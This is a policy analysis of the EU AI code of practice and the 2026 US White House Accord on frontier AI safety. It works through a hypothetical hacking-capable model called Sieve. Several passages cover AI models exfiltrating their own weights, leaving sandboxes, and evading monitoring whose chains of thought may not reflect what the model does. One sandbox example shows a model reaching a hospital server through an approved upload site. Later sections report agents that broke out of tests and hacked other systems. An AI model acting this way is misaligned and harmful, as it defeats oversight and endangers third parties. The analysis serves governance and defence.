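Appendix 4 lists the security measures. The main ones are:

| What the company protects against | Measures |
|---|---|
| Break-ins to its network | Multi-factor login, filters for fraudulent emails, rules on portable drives, regular software updates |
| Theft of stored weights | A register of every copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption, restricted access to data centres |
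| Theft through software that uses the weights | Access only for authorised people and programs, with checks at least every six months; security reviews; limits on output speed |
| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes around models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Weaknesses in the defences themselves | Red-teaming, bug bounties, intrusion detection, a team that responds to alerts |

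Limiting output speed is a simple measure that can make theft much harder. If Sieve's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte per second, but would need almost four months at 100 kilobytes per second. An engineer asking Sieve questions would hardly notice the limit, because a text answer is only a few kilobytes. Attackers with several months could still finish the copy, so the company also needs a way to detect them.

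A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change to the AI Office. It may also strengthen its defences in stages as a model becomes more capable. Both rules are sensible, since a half-trained model that can barely write code doesn't need as much protection as Sieve. The second rule carries some risk, because rebuilding a data centre can take longer than improving a model.

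The code requires outside security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate, so a company that considers its own staff good enough could avoid them entirely. This is a missed opportunity, because a private inspection would have given the AI Office better evidence than the company's own description of its defences.

### Models as insiders

The code's definition of insider threats covers disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models. A model is an insider if it has access to sensitive parts of the company's network. One danger is self-exfiltration, the code's term for a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.

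The measures that help against such a model are technical, since background checks and training courses have no effect on it. Many of them also work against human thieves. For example, an alert for weights being copied to an unmanaged device goes off whether a person or a model is copying them. For models, the code adds sandboxes, such as virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run separately from the real network.

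The stated purpose of the sandboxes is to stop a model from copying itself, but a model could also leave its sandbox to attack another company's servers without moving its weights. Other parts of the code cover that danger by requiring the developer to assess before release the risk of losing control of the model, and to report any serious breach. But Appendix 4 doesn't list sandboxes as a protection for third parties, which matters for a model like Sieve.

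### The exemption for weaker models

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing a weaker model when a stronger one is free, so expensive defences would add little protection.

The meaning of "inferior" is unclear for a model with uneven abilities. Suppose a downloadable model is better than Sieve at writing, mathematics and general knowledge, but can break into only 12 of the 100 test networks. Sieve may be weaker overall, but a criminal who stole it would still gain a great deal. The code requires companies to interpret every measure in light of the code's aim of reducing systemic risk, so Sieve's developer should compare the two models on cyber offence and conclude that the exemption doesn't apply. The rule would be clearer if it required a comparison for each risk, as the code does when it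 exempts similar models from external testing.

The exemption also removes the duty to use sandboxes. A model slightly weaker than a downloadable one can still do damage if it gets out of a test environment, and the existence of a stronger model elsewhere doesn't reduce that damage. Removing the duty therefore makes sense only if theft is the sole concern.

### Looking for misuse after release

Measure 3.5 requires companies to monitor a model from the day it goes on the market until they retire it. The purpose is to find out whether the risk might have become unacceptable and whether the model report needs updating. The code lists eleven example methods that companies must take into account, but they don't have to use any particular one.

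The company can collect reports from other people through channels such as feedback forms, anonymous reporting systems and bug bounties. It can also search for signs of misuse in public sources such as software repositories, forums, social media and known malware. Its own records can help too, including logs of users' prompts, breaches of its usage rules, and chains of thought (the text in which many models work through a problem before answering).

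These sources are most useful together. Suppose a security firm publishes a new piece of malware that attacks water-treatment plants. Sieve's developer notices that parts of the code resemble Sieve's usual output, searches its logs for similar answers, and finds an account that asked for the program in 30 small pieces over two months. None of those requests looked dangerous alone, and without the published malware the developer would not have known what to search for.

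Measure 3.5 is mainly about gathering information, and it doesn't explicitly require the developer to close an abusive customer's account. The developer must keep the model's overall risk acceptable, and the code gives filtering inputs and outputs as one example of a safeguard. But one abusive customer might not make the overall risk unacceptable. A company would still have strong reasons to close the account, including its reputation and the risk of a lawsuit.

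A company must monitor its model inside the products it sells. It has no equivalent duty for products that other firms build with it, where it may see much less of what users do. The monitoring duty also doesn't cover a model that only the company's staff use, although the code's lighter tests and incident rules still apply to it.

### Free access for outside evaluators

Companies must also give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to a model after release, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with any chains of thought. Without free access, a university group running 20,000 tests at €3 each would need €60,000.

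The company chooses among applicants using criteria it publishes, and the code doesn't define an adequate number of testers. A company could write criteria that favour testers it expects to be lenient. According to the European Commission, the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, exists to help signatories apply the code consistently. It could agree on a minimum number of testers.

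Once evaluators have access, the code bars the company from training its models on their questions or the model's answers without permission, which stops it from teaching a model to pass a particular test. The company also may not retaliate against evaluators for their tests or what they publish by legal or technical means, such as suing them or blocking their accounts.

This protection applies only if the evaluators do not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure can't let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary".

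Suppose an evaluator finds a prompt that gets past Sieve's filters. The developer has six weeks to fix the filters before the evaluator can publish the finding, so it has a good reason to hurry. But one accepted reason for a longer delay is that publication would materially increase systemic risk. If the filters still aren't fixed after six weeks, publication would help criminals, so a developer that is slow to fix them has a stronger case for more time. The AI Office should be suspicious of any company that uses this exception often.

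### Monitoring misuse and protecting privacy

People tell AI models about their illnesses, marriages and unfinished business plans. A company that reads everything will catch more criminals, but it will also read a lot of private material unrelated to any crime. To address this, the code lists "privacy-preserving" logging as an example of good monitoring. It doesn't specify how long companies may keep ordinary logs, when an employee may read a conversation or whether the company should tell the user afterwards.

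Misuse is rare, which makes the conflict worse. Suppose a model has 10 million users, 100 of whom are trying to plan serious attacks. An automated filter flags 90 of them, but it also flags one in every thousand innocent users, or about 10,000 people. If employees read all the flagged conversations, they invade the privacy of more than a hundred innocent people for every attacker they find.

If a second automated check cleared 95% of the innocent users but also wrongly cleared 20% of the attackers, employees would then read the conversations of about 572 people, 72 of them attackers. About 9,500 innocent people would keep their privacy, but 18 attackers who would otherwise have been caught would escape. These numbers are invented, but any company that monitors for misuse has to weigh users' privacy against missed attackers. The acceptable number of missed attackers depends on what they could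 do with the model.

Deciding how long to keep logs is just as difficult. If someone sends Sieve one piece of an attack each week for ten weeks and the developer deletes logs after 30 days, the developer never holds more than five pieces at once. Keeping logs for a year would reveal the whole pattern, but it would also create a year-long record of everyone's conversations, which hackers could steal and courts could demand.

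The code deals with privacy more directly after a serious incident. Companies redact their incident reports as far as other EU law requires and keep the relevant documents for at least five years, subject to the same law. Evaluators who come across confidential user data must collect only what they need, must not pass it on, and must delete it as soon as they legally can.

The code's most useful general principle is that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. For example, the developer could log everything its 50 vetted security firms do with Sieve, because these customers know about the logging and have access to a dangerous capability. It could monitor a weaker public version with automated checks and delete most of the logs within weeks. This would protect most people's privacy, though an attacker who needed only the weaker version would be harder to catch.

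### When anyone can download the weights

Monitoring is much less effective once a company publishes a model's weights, because the company can no longer see users' questions or the model's answers, or close the accounts of people who misuse it.

The developer can still use some of the code's methods, such as studying new malware, reading public forums, collecting feedback and supporting academic research. But these mostly reveal misuse after someone has tried it, and the developer may not be able to tell whether its own model was involved. Watermarks don't help much either, because people who control the software can often switch them off.

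The code requires a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model when its risk becomes unacceptable, but this rule has little effect after the company publishes the model for download. If a company finds that criminals are using a model on its own servers, it can add filters or withdraw the model. If they have downloaded it, the company can warn victims and publish a safer version, but the criminals can keep using the old one.

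The most useful safeguard is to delay publishing the weights. One of the code's examples is to keep them private at first and widen access gradually, based on monitoring results. Sieve's developer could offer the model on its own servers for six months and publish the weights only if it finds little serious misuse. Monitoring would still underestimate the danger somewhat, because criminals behave differently when a company is watching and the filters are on, so the developer would also need to test a version without safeguards.

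Open weights do help oversight in one way, because any researcher can test the model without applying for access or worrying that the company will block their account. More outside testers would probably find more flaws, but the developer couldn't fix them in copies already downloaded.

Commitment 6 requires a company to protect a model's weights until it makes them public, even if it has already announced the publication date. The commitment ends at publication because the weights can no longer be stolen.

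### Reporting serious incidents

Under Commitment 9, companies must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on what the model led to, directly or indirectly:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
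| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies have longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach. One good reason is that a breach can spread to other victims within hours, while it can take longer to establish whether a model contributed to a death.

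The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report covers when the incident happened, who suffered what harm, the chain of events, the model's role, and what the company has done or recommends that the authorities do. If the company doesn't know something yet, it must say so in the report. A full analysis of the causes can follow.

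The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. An incident is resolved once the company has repaired the harm where possible and dealt with the systemic risk. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution.

Suppose attackers use Sieve to destroy the control system of a water-treatment plant on 1 March. The developer learns of Sieve's role from the police on 9 March, so its first report is due by 11 March. If it reports on 11 March, it must send an update by 8 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, it must send the final report by 19 June.

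If the plant had restarted from a backup the next morning, the disruption would have been reversible, and the two-day deadline would probably not have applied. The attack would still have been a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer would have had five days to report it. The longer deadline is strange if other plants use the same control system, because their operators would want a warning just as quickly.

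Counting the reporting deadline from when a company becomes aware of an incident is fair, since nobody can report something they don't know about, but it also gives careless companies more time. The code tries to prevent this by requiring companies to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other developers how to report incidents. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to delay.

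Near misses have no separate reporting deadline. A company has to take them into account when it reviews its risk assessment, and include relevant data about them when it reports a serious incident. If Sieve got out of its sandbox and an engineer stopped it before it did any damage, the AI Office might not hear about it for months.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Commitment 7 requires signatories to give the AI Office a full model report by the time a model goes on the market. They have to publish only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk (Commitment 10).

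| Subject | AI Office | Public, where a summary is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | All results relevant to systemic risk, how testers obtained them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | High-level description of the results of the risk assessment |
| Decision to release | Detailed justification, safety margins, and the conditions under which the reasoning would fail | No specific requirement |
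| Safeguards | Every safety and security measure, and the limits of the safety measures | High-level description |
| Plans | How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Reports by the deadlines above | No requirement |

The random samples are a clever requirement. A company can summarise a test in a flattering way, but five samples it didn't choose let the AI Office see how the model actually behaved. The Office can also ask for many more.

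The report can't contain redactions unless national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late, but must immediately provide an interim version with its reasons for release. It must update the report if something seriously undermines those reasons. It must also update reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed. The AI Office can ask for further documents, including a detailed description of the model's architecture. Companies must keep these documents for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

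Companies may leave out of the public summary any details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. For Sieve, the public might learn that the model had "elevated cyber capabilities" and that only vetted firms could use it, while the AI Office would learn the model's exact test score and the 15-point margin the developer added.

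A good argument for this division is that a detailed account of Sieve's defences would help people get past them. But the margin would not help an attacker, and independent researchers could have checked whether it was large enough. The code would be better if it required companies to publish their tiers and margins, except for details that would help attackers. As it stands, the public depends on the AI Office to notice a weak argument, or on companies to publish more than the code requires.

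### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. In a large company, Sieve's developer could assign them as follows:

- A risk committee of the board oversees the whole process.
- The head of research, whose work creates the risk, is responsible for managing it and for responding to serious incidents.
- A chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products, supports and monitors that work and carries out risk assessments.
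- The head of internal audit checks whether the process is adequate and reports to the board.

A company that follows this model, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to meet the duty. Smaller companies can use a simpler version. Everyone with one of these responsibilities must also have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Without these, a risk officer might have to ask the head of research for computing time, and would then be less independent.

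The code has no rule for resolving disagreements between these people. If the head of research wants a margin of 10 points for Sieve and the chief risk officer wants 15, Commitment 8 gives neither a veto. The company must explain in the model report how it made the decision, so the AI Office might learn of the disagreement, but only after the model is on the market.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on these four responsibilities because it finds they need the most clarification. It interprets the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist.

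Commitment 8 also requires companies to promote "a healthy risk culture". Examples include letting staff challenge decisions, telling them about the whistleblower policy every year, and not punishing anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. These are signs of a healthy culture, so a company that lacked one would not automatically break the commitment. It is unclear whether the protection covers an employee who goes to a newspaper instead of an authority.

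EU whistleblower law applies whatever the code requires, but the experts who led the drafting thought the law left gaps. In 2025 they recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office, with anonymous communication and the same rights that whistleblowers have when they report to national authorities. The Commission has since launched a confidential whistleblower tool (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). The tool makes it easier to report a danger safely, but it doesn't by itself give employees legal protection if their employer finds out they made the report.

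### The Commission's requests for information

The AI Office began checking these practices in August 2026, when it sent leading developers its first requests for information. Reports give two dates for the requests, and the earlier, 24 August, is probably correct because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* covered them on 26 August. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their legal duties, according to Mätzler.

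All the companies replied. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the AI Office was analysing the replies, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Commission had published no findings from the answers by early December.

By then the Commission was more concerned with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public. The Commission requested information from them in October, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported, and sent further questions on 6 November.

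When Virkkunen explained the November questions, she confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, but said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This is a weakness in incident reporting, because a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can't help if the company hasn't noticed it.

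The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asked, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If these reports are correct, some of the methods in Measure 3.5 will become less useful. For example, reading a model's chain of thought helps only if the text reflects what the model is doing.

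In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any proceedings would face a dispute over whether the AI Act's current rules apply to research, testing or development. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, argue that they don't. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Bloomberg's sources suggested another route, treating the incidents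 as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The code is clearer than the Act on this point. Its duty to report serious incidents applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, so they have accepted that duty whatever the outcome of the legal dispute. But the Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, not the code.

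The AI Office also has limited means to check what companies tell it. In October, it had about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express. The experts who led the drafting had called for 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. Uuk reported that several civil society groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders in November, saying that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including the results of model evaluations.

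## The 2026 White House Accord and government testing before release

The United States has no federal law on advanced models comparable to the European Union's, which lets the European Commission fine a company that gives it misleading answers. The Trump administration therefore relied on two voluntary arrangements in 2026. In June, an executive order invited developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to have outsiders audit their safety controls.

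### The June executive order

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after cancelling a ceremony for an earlier version. O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reports that he had told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for access to models 90 days before release, and the final order cut this to 30.

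The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) applies to "covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities reach a certain threshold in classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

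For Sieve, the hypothetical model that finds software flaws, the process would go roughly like this:

1. While Sieve is still in development, its developer asks the government whether it is a covered model.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive Sieve early.
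4. The developer releases Sieve more widely when it chooses.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. If partners get Sieve on 1 May and the public gets it on 1 June, the government's access could start on 1 April. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could also grant access for only two days.

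The order gives the government no power to block a release, and it rules out mandatory licensing. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) notes that officials can raise concerns privately with the developer or prepare the government's own systems for the model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate to find and fix software flaws. If Sieve found 300 flaws in hospital software during its month with the government, hospitals could start fixing them before criminals had the same tool.

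Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but notes how much institutional structure it creates. According to EY, some opponents fear that the scheme will lead to mandatory reviews, or that companies will suffer for staying out. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach, but told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent". He worried that the government could use that discretion against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic, which was fighting the administration over a Pentagon contract.

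### A secret framework with no public list of participants

The order gave officials 60 days to design the scheme, and they finished by the start of August. A White House official confirmed this but did not immediately explain how the government would report results or what metrics it would use (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

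The framework was still secret on 10 September. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say whether they took part. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly".

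This makes it difficult to establish who takes part. The clearest case is OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review. For other companies the evidence is weaker:

- Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May, before the order, to share early versions of their models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).
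- The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests on 4 August, and reportedly invited OpenAI and Google too. Anthropic had said in June that it looked forward to helping implement the order.

Making an agreement with CAISI is separate from joining the June scheme, and a company can attend a meeting without ever submitting a model.

Large companies also had an advantage in learning the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked it to publish the framework. Small developers can't prepare for the review if they don't know what the government looks for.

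There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because models can learn the answers to tests that circulate widely, as Max Fenkell of Scale AI explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. His company had built a test of 600 chemistry questions with CAISI, which the administration has since renamed CAISSI to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". But this doesn't justify hiding the rules, because nobody could cheat by knowing who sees the results, how long a review takes or what officials do when a model worries them.

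CAISSI is also a small body to rely on. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to an Associated Press story in América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain models. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political officials could change or suppress its findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more money. Outsiders would be more likely to notice interference if CAISSI resumed publishing its reports.

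### What six companies promised in September

Six companies signed the Accord on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which accepted the 2023 commitments, are not among the signatories. The Accord, whose full title includes "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page long, with a second page for signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached beyond their test environments.

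The six companies promised four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length.

The first layer is internal controls. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment. The Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to monitor. The controls must also "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

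That last promise is the most specific in the Accord. Unlike the EU code's rules on sandboxes, it covers attacks on other organisations' systems. The promise on capabilities is weaker because companies only have to monitor them. If Sieve's developer wants it to be good at finding flaws, the developer would welcome a jump from 38 networks to 60, and the Accord wouldn't clearly require a new safeguard.

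In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The company has to "empower" this team, but the Accord doesn't specify what powers the team needs. The Accord also doesn't require the team to be separate from the engineers who built the controls, so those engineers might be checking their own work.

In the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". In the fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

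The board committee gives an auditor a way to reach the directors when managers don't want to listen. This matters because a company may have enormous financial incentives to release a model quickly, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. The committee would help less at a company whose chief executive controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. They committed to all of this "regardless of whether this is required of companies".

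### The deadlines set in December

In October, Trump created a task force on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. It has a working group on implementing the Accord, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. On 3 December, task force members met the companies and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) took from a White House statement:

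| Date | What the companies should have done | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for putting internal controls in place | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

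The White House listed SpaceX among the companies at the meeting, but the Accord names xAI instead. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that describes official deadlines for four central goals, but the date for the board committee is only a target.

Oddly, the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so for that month it may have little to measure the company against. Completing an audit takes much longer than hiring an auditor, and the reported dates include no deadline for it. The board committee could therefore hold its first review in January without a report from the auditor. It's unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own.

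The task force may not have long to check. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it established itself for 120 days. Unless someone extends its term, it will expire in mid-February, about two weeks after the last deadline.

The task force is also working on incident reporting, which is not one of the Accord's four layers. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, is developing ways for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force could make this demand more concrete by setting reporting deadlines, as the EU code does.

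### Auditing the controls and testing the model

An auditor who checks whether controls operate as intended can find that every one of them does, even though the model is still dangerous.

Suppose Sieve's developer runs every test of the model in a sandbox that can connect only to five approved websites. If Sieve tries any other address, the system sends an alert, and an engineer must respond within an hour. The external auditor checks 200 tests and 40 alerts. She finds that every test ran in the sandbox and that an engineer responded to each alert in time. She correctly reports that the control is operating as intended.

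However, one of the five approved websites lets anyone upload and run a program. Sieve could use that website to attack a hospital's server without setting off an alert. The auditor didn't find this because nobody had designed the control to prevent it.

A model evaluation might have found the problem in an afternoon. Testers could set up a dummy server outside the sandbox, ask Sieve to break into it and watch what happens. But a tester who spends May trying to get Sieve out of its sandbox won't discover that the engineers stopped answering alerts in August. A company needs both kinds of check because they answer different questions:

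| Safeguard | What an auditor of controls checks | What a tester of the model checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Did every test run inside it? | Can Sieve get out? |
| Filter on requests | Was it on for every customer? | Can a criminal still get a working attack? |
| Risk threshold | Did the company compare the test score with it before release? | Is the test score accurate? |

Neither kind of check would catch a threshold that is too lenient, like the one Birch set for biological weapons.

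How much an audit under the Accord will reveal depends partly on what "as intended" means. The sandbox passes if the developer writes that its purpose is to send alerts about unapproved addresses. If the stated purpose is to keep Sieve from reaching anyone else's systems, the open website is a failure, and a good auditor should look for it. The second reading fits the Accord better, since the Accord's stated aim is for the technology itself to behave as intended. But a company that wants an easy audit has a reason to describe its controls narrowly.

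The Accord also lets companies choose an "auditor or evaluator", and an evaluator might well test the model directly. The White House's December statement describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which sounds broader than checking controls. The companies could clarify this by publishing what they have hired their auditors to do.

### What the Accord leaves open

Many of the details that would make an audit useful are missing:

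- The Accord doesn't set qualifications for auditors or rules on their independence. A company can choose its own auditor and pay the bill.
- It doesn't specify how auditors should test the controls or how much access they need.
- Companies don't have to publish the findings or send them to the government.
- There are no risk thresholds, so each company decides how much danger is acceptable.
- Nobody receives the power to stop a release, and the board committee has no instructions for what to do about a serious problem.
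- No federal agency supervises compliance, and there are no penalties.

The Accord calls for companies to resolve problems "promptly" but doesn't require them to do so before a launch, and this gap could matter most. Suppose an auditor discovers on 1 March that Sieve's filter is off for 3% of customers, and the developer plans to launch a stronger version on 5 March. The developer could launch on schedule, repair the filter on 20 March and report to the board committee that it had fixed the problem.

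The Accord's scope is also unclear. It refers to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that far more companies deploy models than train them. A bank that builds a customer service tool on one of these models, for example, has made no commitments under the Accord.

### Flexible self-regulation or too little accountability

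The best argument for the Accord is that detailed technical rules would become outdated. A 2026 regulation that specified how to build a sandbox might be useless against a model from 2028. National Law Review argues that a requirement for effective controls and independent testing could last longer, and that companies may have technical knowledge that regulators lack. It also notes that banks and manufacturers already rely on independent testing. The argument is stronger because CAISSI, with $10 million a year, can't inspect every control at six of the world's richest companies.

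Supporters also value the agreement itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it should give people more confidence that the technology "will work as intended". In a Cato blog post, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the framework a positive step in many ways, though he thought it left other questions unanswered.

The main objection concerns accountability. A company that never hires an auditor faces no legal consequence under the Accord, and one that hires a lenient auditor can keep the report private. National Law Review warns that the public may then have to take the company's word that it passed. The signatories also disagreed about how much they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the Accord was only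 "a start". Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

The critics are right about accountability, and a law could address their point while preserving flexibility. It could require every frontier developer to hire a qualified auditor and publish a summary of the findings, but leave the design of the controls to the company. The argument that rules age badly applies to technical specifications, but a requirement to publish the auditor's conclusion will make just as much sense in 2028.

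Congress has similar proposals. A draft House bill from June would require third-party audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, though EY thought sweeping federal legislation was unlikely in 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress was considering in October, also includes independent evaluation. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time".

Legislation could also reduce the antitrust risk in the companies' plan to write standards together, because they would have less need to agree among themselves if Congress or a regulator set the minimum standards. Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses can break antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for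 regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

### When a broken promise could break the law

Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies. Breaking the Accord isn't illegal in itself, but the FTC enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, and a company can deceive its customers with a voluntary promise. Broadly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices.

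Suppose Sieve's developer tells customers that an independent auditor checks its controls, but has never hired one. The claim is specific and false, and a customer might well choose Sieve because of it, so the FTC would have a good case. If the developer only claims to have "robust" controls and an attacker gets past them, the case would be much harder to prove, because good controls sometimes fail and "robust" has no exact meaning.

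In a third case, the developer signs the Accord, never mentions it to customers and quietly disbands its internal team a year later. The FTC might then have to argue that a promise made at the White House was likely to influence people who bought the product. Its case would be easier to make if the company had said publicly, even once, that it still followed the Accord.

The law on deception also does little for victims who never relied on the promise. A hospital that Sieve attacks, for example, may not be a customer of its developer. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, meaning those causing substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere. That power doesn't depend on a promise, but a model that escapes during a test would be a less familiar case.

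The agency's leaders want to use these powers cautiously. In April 2026, Ferguson told senators that the FTC would use its existing authority against deception and harm, but would not take on a broader role in AI unless Congress told it to (VanDruff and Cahill, 2026, *FTC Oversight Hearing*). He said that it must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Even a successful case might not compensate harmed consumers, because the FTC has lost a power to obtain money for them, which Commissioner Mark Meador asked Congress to restore.

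Ferguson's independence is another concern. He sits on the task force implementing the Accord and leads its committee on law enforcement and responsibility. Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and after another commissioner left, only Ferguson and Meador remained. Ferguson told senators that White House officials had not asked him to take up or drop cases. Still, a case against a signatory would embarrass a president who has presented the Accord as an achievement.

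In late October, Crowell & Moring listed the FTC among regulators investigating alleged harms from AI more and more aggressively. The firm did not connect these investigations to the Accord, and an investigation does not establish that a company broke the law.

The FTC could find it easier to act after 31 December, when the companies are due to announce how they will put their controls in place. If an announcement is specific, an employee or a customer could show that it was false, so a cautious company lawyer will probably recommend keeping it vague.

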